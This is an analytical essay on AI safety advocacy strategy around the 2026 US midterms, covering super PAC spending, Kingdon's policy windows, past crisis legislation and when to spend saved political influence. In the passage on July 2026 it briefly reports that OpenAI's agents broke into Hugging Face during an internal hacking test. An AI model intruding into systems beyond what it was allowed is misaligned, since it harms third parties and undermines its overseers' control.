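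How strong a bill to propose depends partly on how many attempts there is time for. Nearly two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. Someone who expects a critical period in 2032 has time to lose once and return with a smaller bill. If she expects it at the end of 2028, she has time for perhaps one attempt, so her first bill should be the strongest one that the governor or president is likely to sign.

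## Spending money on elections

People who can't persuade current legislators can try to help elect different ones. Unlike a minister's goodwill, money doesn't fade when unused. A donor can easily save it for a later election, but it is harder to know what spending it will achieve.

### How a donation becomes influence

American law limits how much a person can give directly to a candidate for Congress. A super PAC, a type of political action committee, can raise unlimited sums and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of this spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. FEC. Some nonprofits also spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

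Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it a few months later as a counterweight, and Anthropic is a major funder. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

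The advertisements seldom mention AI. In Illinois's Democratic primaries in March, advertisements from AI and cryptocurrency groups were mostly promises to fight President Trump, according to Fortune (2026). Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that by August researchers had catalogued more than 175 advertisements paid for with AI money, most of which did not discuss AI. A candidate's victory is therefore poor evidence that voters agree with the donors about AI.

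Donors may spend on elections to gain access to the winner, to elect someone who already agrees with them and will act without being asked, or to frighten other politicians. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, tried to frighten them in 2024 by spending heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown and claiming credit for his defeat. Fear is the cheapest of these methods because a single defeat can influence hundreds of legislators, and if a threat works, the donor can keep the money for the next one. But a threat can also fail publicly, as it did in 2026, when the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate and he won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that Fairshake's hold over Congress is now much weaker.

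Politicians may also take positions that the groups supporting them oppose. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Access to politicians is most useful to people who want to stop a law, because a federal bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and its opponents can block it at any of these stages. The same access may therefore be more useful to Leading the Future than to Public First.

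### What the win rates hide

NDTV Profit published a count of the results a few days after the election.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own figures | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59 percent) | 41 (85 percent), with two races uncalled |

These totals are larger than the $79 million that Stan reports for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races, probably because the networks also spent on other things. Adding up committee reports can also exaggerate spending, because the same money may be counted once when it is transferred to another committee and again when that committee buys an advertisement. By mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of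 2028* (2026).

Leading the Future's higher win rate does not show that it spent its money better. If p is each candidate's chance of winning without the network's help, the number of extra victories the network can expect to have caused is

(candidates elected) − (sum of p over all the candidates it backed)

A network that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 30 percent chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. These odds are invented, but Leading the Future put much of its general-election money into safe seats. Fairshake's wins also came mostly from favourites. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

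Most of Leading the Future's riskier bets failed. The group and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, but she lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Republicans the group backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. Public First did worse with its Republicans than with its Democrats. For example, it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques through his Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Democrats. In a good year for Republicans, the same choices might have given Public First a much better win rate.

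AI contributed somewhat to the wave. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But voters angry about a data centre near their homes may not care whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities.

Both networks concentrated on primaries. In a safe seat, the primary decides who will serve, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election, so advertising can matter more. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. A few days before the election, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

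### Three authors of state AI laws

Of that $50.7 million, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. According to Fortune (2026), his side had $19 million, counting all the groups that wanted AI regulation. He came second of five candidates in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, received 39 percent of the vote. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda as Bores.

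Lasher had been the expected nominee from the start, so Bores might have lost without any attack. The attack also did little for Leading the Future's aims, since the seat went to another supporter of regulation. One person familiar with the network's strategy thought it was unlikely to attack another candidate this way, according to a report on the website of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the race that Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Their complaints may have done more to limit the industry's spending than Public First's $15 million did.

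Public First's spending is easier to defend as protection for other legislators than as an attempt to win one seat. Suppose it raised Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that he would certainly have voted for a strong AI bill while Lasher has a 90 percent chance of doing so. The spending then added an expected 0.02 votes for the bill. If it also showed 50 other legislators that someone would defend them, and this made each of them one percentage point more likely to vote for the bill, that added an expected 0.5 votes, or 25 times as much. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the bills that Bores might have written.

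Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It also spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican whom Rutinel unseated. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that another super PAC focused on AI regulation spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary.

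Public First spent 25 times as much on the candidate who lost as against Evans. Rutinel made his AI work central to his campaign, but he was a Democrat in a competitive district in a Democratic year, and nobody can tell how much the money helped him. The two victories show that writing a contested AI law doesn't have to end a political career, even when the law fails, as Wiener's first one did. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a state senate seat after resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Legislators who saw these results have less reason to fear the industry's money than in 2025.

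### Betting on one approach

Leicht, in *The Flood*, argued before the election that the AI safety coalition had committed itself too heavily to one strategy, which was to defeat any early deal to override state laws because it expected its position to improve with time. It had also joined a broad alliance of unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never accept such a deal. When Obernolte and Trahan's draft AI bill offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding many state laws, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children. Leicht thought the bill would probably have failed anyway, but feared that other politicians would learn not to propose anything new.

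He blamed a lack of choice more than the organisations. Donors had only a few credible groups to give to, so those groups grew and attracted more money. A small cluster is also easy to oppose. When one network backs a candidate, its rival has a reason to attack that candidate and can do so with less money, as in Bores's race. Leicht reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI. If so, the fight over Bores may have frightened more legislators than it reassured.

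Political operatives on the safety side replied that the fight was unavoidable. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and chosen Bores as its target, and they argued that letting it defeat him unopposed would have given it the reputation Fairshake had after 2024. This is a good argument for defending him, but a weaker one for spending nearly twice as much as the attackers, and it doesn't explain why the money had to come from so few groups. Supporters of a single strategy also argued that Democrats would lead on regulating technology and could not do so without unions and child-safety groups.

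The election strengthened that argument, since Democrats will control Congress from January. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them, so a federal AI law still needs Republican support. In July, before the election, Public First started a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Other groups have also formed, including Guardrails Alliance, which began in June with backing from tech workers. The coalition is therefore broader than when Leicht wrote, though most of the new groups lean towards Democrats.

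### When the money comes from an AI company

Anthropic said it gave money because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, according to WYSU (2026). Its $40 million went to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, on the condition that none of it pay for elections. The condition does less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that in one quarter the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that supported Bores. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the network.

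The gifts make it easy to describe a dispute about public safety as one between two companies. White told WYSU that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic among the AI donors that have together given more than $180 million to influence policy. Few voters will notice, since the advertisements rarely mention AI, but legislators and their staff will, and safety researchers may later need to convince them.

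The damage is probably greatest among Republicans, whose votes are needed to pass a federal law. The Amodeis' personal donations have gone almost entirely to Democrats. Freedom Bunker's *Republicans Fear Anthropic's IPO Will Create '200 George Soroses'* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who warned, before Anthropic's share sale, that it would create "200 George Soroses", a reference to the financier who funds progressive causes. The article is partisan and also quotes a Republican strategist who wasn't worried, but the warning shows how opponents could turn AI safety into a party issue by pointing at its donors.

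Refusing company money also has a drawback, because it would leave the part of the industry fighting regulation nearly unopposed. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a group that wants less money in politics, told The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that he would abolish all these super PACs if he could, but that while they exist, he prefers that some of the money support regulation. Other groups have far less to spend. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that wants limits on AI, spent $6.5 million on the midterms, about a tenth of Public First's total.

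### Building for 2028

In March 2025, some people in the AI safety movement were already warning that the movement's first campaign should not be the 2028 presidential election, because it would have to succeed in that one. The movement didn't know who its supporters were, which messages worked or which issues voters trusted it on, and it could learn these things only by competing in elections.

The midterms showed that a candidate can campaign on regulating AI and win, and that a large attack can drive away the attacker's donors. They provided less evidence about which arguments about AI persuade people, because so many advertisements avoided the subject and the Democratic wave obscured the effect of those that didn't. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together is starting a $1.1 million research effort on how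 to talk to voters about AI. The budget is less than a tenth of what Public First spent on Bores, and the results could be useful to many candidates.

Anthropic is also preparing for the 2028 election. *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme that will offer education on AI policy to candidates in both parties on equal terms, prepare the company's executives for those conversations, and plan for the party conventions and the transition to a new administration. Working with both parties means Anthropic doesn't have to guess the winner, and an adviser who learns about AI from the programme in 2027 may be writing policy in 2029. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini he had not seen such a formal effort before. He suspects it is meant to shape or prevent regulation. Candidates would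 have less reason for that suspicion if groups without a stake in the company offered the same briefings.

Under a rule that the Democratic National Committee presented in November, presidential candidates who want to join its primary debates must promise to denounce certain super PAC and nonprofit advertisements that support them or attack their rivals. Advertisements only about policy are exempt. A donor who wants the next Democratic president to care about AI safety may therefore achieve more by paying for research, briefings and policy campaigns than by backing one candidate, who might have to denounce the donor's advertisements.

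The break-even test for saved influence also applies to money. If there is a 40 percent chance that the most important decisions come before the next president takes office in January 2029, a dollar saved for the presidential race must achieve at least about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as much as a dollar spent now. This calculation treats saved money as worthless if the decisions come early and ignores any lasting benefit from spending now. That benefit could be large, because senators elected in 2026 will normally serve until January 2033, after the Metaculus median for general AI.

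Even a donor who prefers to wait can't leave everything until 2028. Leicht points out that a new group needs a track record, experienced staff and tested messages before politicians will trust it, and these take time. Some Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until about May 2027, when presidential campaigns will already be forming. He advises them to say now what they would fund, so that others can start building it. If they expect the critical period before 2029, they should concentrate on the Congress that voters have just elected, where Wiener and Rutinel will need expert staff and Republican co-sponsors well before more advertising is needed.

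## Preparing for a crisis and recognising when to act

Wiener, Rutinel and the other new members of Congress will arrive in January 2027 with AI proposals that could take years to pass, though a disaster might get one passed within weeks. Many people who are saving their influence over AI are waiting for such a moment, so they need to prepare for it and recognise it when it comes.

### Policy windows

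The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews about American health and transport policy. He argued that three processes run mostly independently. Disasters, statistics and complaints make officials see some conditions as problems. Specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants them. Elections, new appointments and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. Policy can change during a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

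Some policy windows are predictable, such as the yearly defence bill or the first months of a new administration, while disasters open others without warning. They close when people feel they have dealt with the problem, an attempt to address it fails, news coverage shifts to other subjects or sympathetic officials leave. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and use their time, money and reputation to promote it as the solution to a suitable problem.

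His account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones. Specialists produce so many proposals that almost any law will resemble some earlier proposal, so a resemblance doesn't prove that the proposal influenced the law.

### Whether crises reward people who have prepared

gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, claims that the proposals and relationships that exist before a crisis almost entirely determine the law that follows it. The essay's examples are the 2008 bank rescue, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks and the PATRIOT Act of 2001.

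The bank rescue is the best-documented case. In the spring of 2008 two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what to do if banks ran short of capital. Swagel (2009) recalls that it went through more than a dozen versions in discussions with the Federal Reserve. Its four options were to buy the banks' bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. In April the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, took both men to show the plan to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

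According to gabsherm, the Treasury had drafted its three-page bill months before the crisis, but in Swagel's account only the memo dated from the spring. The Treasury sent Congress the bill within five days of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy on September 15. Swagel later thought it was a mistake to make the bill so sparse. One clause, which barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, caused an uproar. The House rejected the rescue on September 29, and share prices fell almost 9 percent that day. On October 3, Congress passed an amended version with several layers of oversight.

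The spring's work may have helped most after the law passed. Paulson had asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets, but his staff learned that even small test auctions would probably have to wait until December. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018) explains that the law defined "troubled assets" broadly enough to let the Treasury buy stakes in banks instead, which was another of the memo's four options. The Treasury presented that programme to the banks ten days after the law passed.

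The same plan had been useless six months earlier. When the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the Treasury had a fresh example of the danger. It also had the contacts it needed and would soon have a plan. But the economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it "unimaginable" that Congress would approve such a fund, so the Treasury didn't ask for one. Jester and colleagues add that officials feared a refusal could itself set off the collapse they wanted to prevent. Waiting also had a drawback, because Paulson and Bernanke could then get the money only by announcing that the financial system was close to failure. Swagel believes this contributed to the sudden fall in spending that followed.

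The law on reporting cyberattacks came much more slowly. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, published 82 recommendations. Its staff added 54 draft bills that July (Ma and Montgomery, *2022 Annual Report on Implementation*, 2022). In December 2020 the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered government networks through a software supplier. Inside Cybersecurity noted that a duty to report cyberattacks was one of the commission's key recommendations, so a proposal was ready.

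President Biden signed the reporting law in March 2022, 15 months after the SolarWinds hack was discovered. By then a ransomware attack had hit Colonial Pipeline, and Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* had recommended the commission's proposals as a starting point. Gonzalez, Remaley and colleagues (2022), in *A New Era of Cyber Incident Reporting and Cybersecurity Regulation*, point out that Congress acted just weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the law can't be attributed to SolarWinds alone. It would require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but only once a federal agency had written the rules. *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P'ng, 2025) says the agency had up to 42 months to do so. Almost five years could pass between the discovery of the hack and the first compulsory report. If AI policy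 moved that slowly, a critical period could begin and end before a law took effect.

The commission also succeeded without a crisis. A defence act carried out 25 of its recommendations, and both houses had passed it before the SolarWinds hack became public. Some of the commission's other drafts failed despite the hack. For example, it drafted text to create new cybersecurity committees in the House and Senate, which Ma and Montgomery described in 2022 as still waiting for an emergency large enough to overcome the opposition.

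The evidence on the PATRIOT Act is thinner. gabsherm writes that surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the act, but doesn't trace individual provisions. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of September 11, which is very little time to write such a long law from scratch. Some of the ideas were certainly older. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a far smaller crisis, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers, but Congress left them out of the antiterrorism law it passed the next year.

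These laws are less encouraging for outsiders than the essay's argument suggests, as gabsherm partly concedes. Treasury officials wrote the rescue plan, serving members of Congress led the Solarium Commission, and the wiretapping proposals came from the executive branch. All of these people already had access to the people who would decide. An outside group with an equally good draft would have needed someone in government to adopt it.

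### The crises of 2026

There were several possible windows for influencing AI policy in 2026. One came in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview drew attention for its hacking ability, but Anthropic had little goodwill at the White House to use. Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology* reports that Dario Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and sometimes ignored advisers who wanted him to tone down his opposition. He had gone to Washington in December 2025 to repair relations (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). In June 2026 Trump signed his order on voluntary vetting of advanced models. Mythos may have helped cause it, but it is unclear whose advice Trump took, and the timing alone can't show that Amodei's visit achieved anything.

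In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Legislators responded quickly. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their largest systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and outside audits.

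Lieu and Obernolte had also led the House's AI task force together, so some relationships across party lines already existed. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The July breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Neither bill had become law by December.

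The most promising moment came in September, when Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a Senate AI safety bill. Coxon's resignation was the main reason they began, according to sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the next week. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon before the resignation, which is a documented use of a relationship but doesn't show that his advice changed what Congress did.

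On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia told Trump that there had been too much alarm.

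These replies required little of the companies. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American testing centre, said in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies wanted to choose their own evaluators and set the terms, and were not asking for more oversight by the agency equipped to provide it. Kokotajlo thought the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up, which is one way a window for action closes. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

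Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, mostly deferred to him, according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*. On September 15 two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were still pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, about a week after the window before the midterms had opened, Everett and Gold (2026) called it "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

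On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary 308-word accord at the White House, under which companies should follow safety protocols and monitor their own progress (Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to use outside auditors, whose reports their boards would review (Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*). Amodei had asked for outside evaluators 17 days earlier, so his proposal may have shaped this part, but it is equally possible that everyone settled on the safeguard they found easiest to accept.

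The opponents of regulation had more useful relationships with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI* names David Sacks, Huang and Zuckerberg among those who had prevailed with him so far, even though his treasury secretary and chief of staff had long taken the risks seriously. More than 90 percent of Americans wanted guardrails on AI, but their support and the two officials' concern were not enough to produce a binding rule.

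On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the Force is supposed to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. Clayton must also plan responses to threats from AI, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. This gives outside groups an official to approach, though he may not follow their advice. The Justice Department set up its own task force to be the Force's main contact in the department. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the task force's instructions to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".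 Neither body's announced duties include approving or stopping the release of a model.

The November elections opened a predictable window for AI legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more than a dozen bills and frameworks, from voluntary reporting of flaws to a ban on superintelligence. Cruz said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly to regulate it*. But Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws and might proceed without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. The Solarium Commission's proposal for new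 committees had met similar resistance.

Progress was quickest on a different subject, chip exports. After a scandal at Nvidia in November raised suspicions of Chinese espionage, legislators tried to add export limits to the yearly defence bill. They could draw on at least four existing bills, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some restrictions. This closely fits Kingdon's account, because legislators used a regular yearly bill to apply existing proposals to a problem nobody had expected. The restrictions had not become law by December 1.

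By then the year's crises had produced many drafts, a voluntary accord and two coordinating bodies, but no binding federal law on frontier safety. Preparation helped legislators introduce bills quickly. This record contains no case of a safety group using years of saved goodwill to change a decision. Some may have done so privately, and such successes rarely become public, but they can't be counted without evidence.

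### Preparing drafts and contacts

A useful draft is short enough for an aide to read in ten minutes, with the full legal text attached. It should have a strong version and a weaker one, because nobody knows in advance how much political will a crisis will create. Its drafters should test it against real incidents. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors might have worded their bill differently if they had asked whether it covered the Hugging Face breach. Drafts also go out of date, so someone should revise them at least twice a year and note which annual bills they could be attached to.

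gabsherm recommends circulating proposals early enough that officials will think of them when the problem becomes urgent. Whittlestone suggests starting that conversation with governments that have little interest in AI safety by offering help with crisis preparedness. A minister who doubts that AI could escape human control may still want a plan for a cyberattack on the power grid.

Each proposal needs potential sponsors in both parties and a contact on the staff of every committee that could block it. Companies prepare in the same way. Three days after the accord, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has chairs from both parties, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. A group that can explain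 an incident accurately within a day would be useful to the caucus and could earn credibility before asking for anything.

### Agreeing on signs beforehand

A group that waits for a crisis before deciding what counts as one will lose time to act while it argues. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the "fire alarm" gave an exact date, but real warning signs are ambiguous, so the group should write down in advance what action each sign would justify.

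| Sign | What it would justify | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An incident fills the news. | Sending out the draft and offering briefings | Attention may fade before anyone decides anything. |
| Someone with the power to decide asks for a text. | Using close relationships to support it | The official may want only to appear busy. |
| Leaders schedule a vote, or a company sets a release date. | Asking a large favour for one specific change | Dates slip, and the text may already be final. |
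| A decision will soon be hard to reverse. | Objecting even if the public isn't interested | People often describe decisions as final when they aren't. |
| An important contact is about to leave. | Asking for that contact's help now | A departing official may already have lost her say. |

The group should also decide who may use its influence. If three colleagues ask the same senator's aide for different things in one week, they may use up the aide's patience and get nothing. For each important contact, one named person, with a deputy, should decide whether to make a request, and be able to do so within a day. That person should probably not be the contact's closest friend, who has a reason to protect the relationship, or the author of the proposal, who has a reason to favour acting.

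### False peaks and missed ones

Someone holding influence can use it at a false peak, when attention is high but no decision is near, or wait past the real one. Let p be the chance that this is the real peak, F the loss from using influence at a false one, and M the loss from holding back at the real one. Acting is better if

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 3. If she can ask a favour only once, so that F is 2, she should wait until she is at least 40 percent sure. Sending a draft to an aide uses up almost none of her influence, so F might be 0.1, and a chance of about 3 percent is enough. She can therefore respond to nearly every alarm with small steps like this and save the large request for stronger signs. These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why an adviser whose contact will soon leave should act on weaker signs. F is small for her because her influence would soon be worthless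 anyway.

At a false peak, many people make statements and powerful people agree in general terms, but nobody with the power to decide asks for details, sets a date or commits to anything. If the adviser uses her favour then, the policy stays the same and her contact takes longer to reply afterwards. Much of September 2026 looked like a false peak, although the senators' work on a bill was a real reason to think it wasn't.

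Waiting too long is harder to notice than acting too early because it often has no immediate consequences for the person who waits. She may learn from the news about a decision she had hoped to influence, or hear from a contact that her advice would have been useful last week. The clearest warning is that the signs she wrote down as cues to act keep appearing and she keeps finding reasons to discount them.

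Influence can also peak at different times for different people. An adviser close to Thune's or Cruz's staff may have had her best chance in September, because Republicans will lose control of the Senate in January. Someone who knows the incoming Democratic committee chairs will probably have more influence in 2027.

Reviewing each request afterwards helps the adviser tell these errors apart. Before asking, she should record what she wants, how likely she thinks she is to get it, and how much influence she expects to use up. Two weeks after the request, and again after six months, she can check whether the decision changed, whether it might have changed without her, and whether her contact still returns her calls. If she gave a request a 30 percent chance and it failed, making it may still have been a good decision. If requests she rated at 70 percent keep failing, she is mistaking attention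 for willingness to act and should look for stronger signs of that willingness before asking. If nearly all her requests succeed, she is probably asking too late or for too little.
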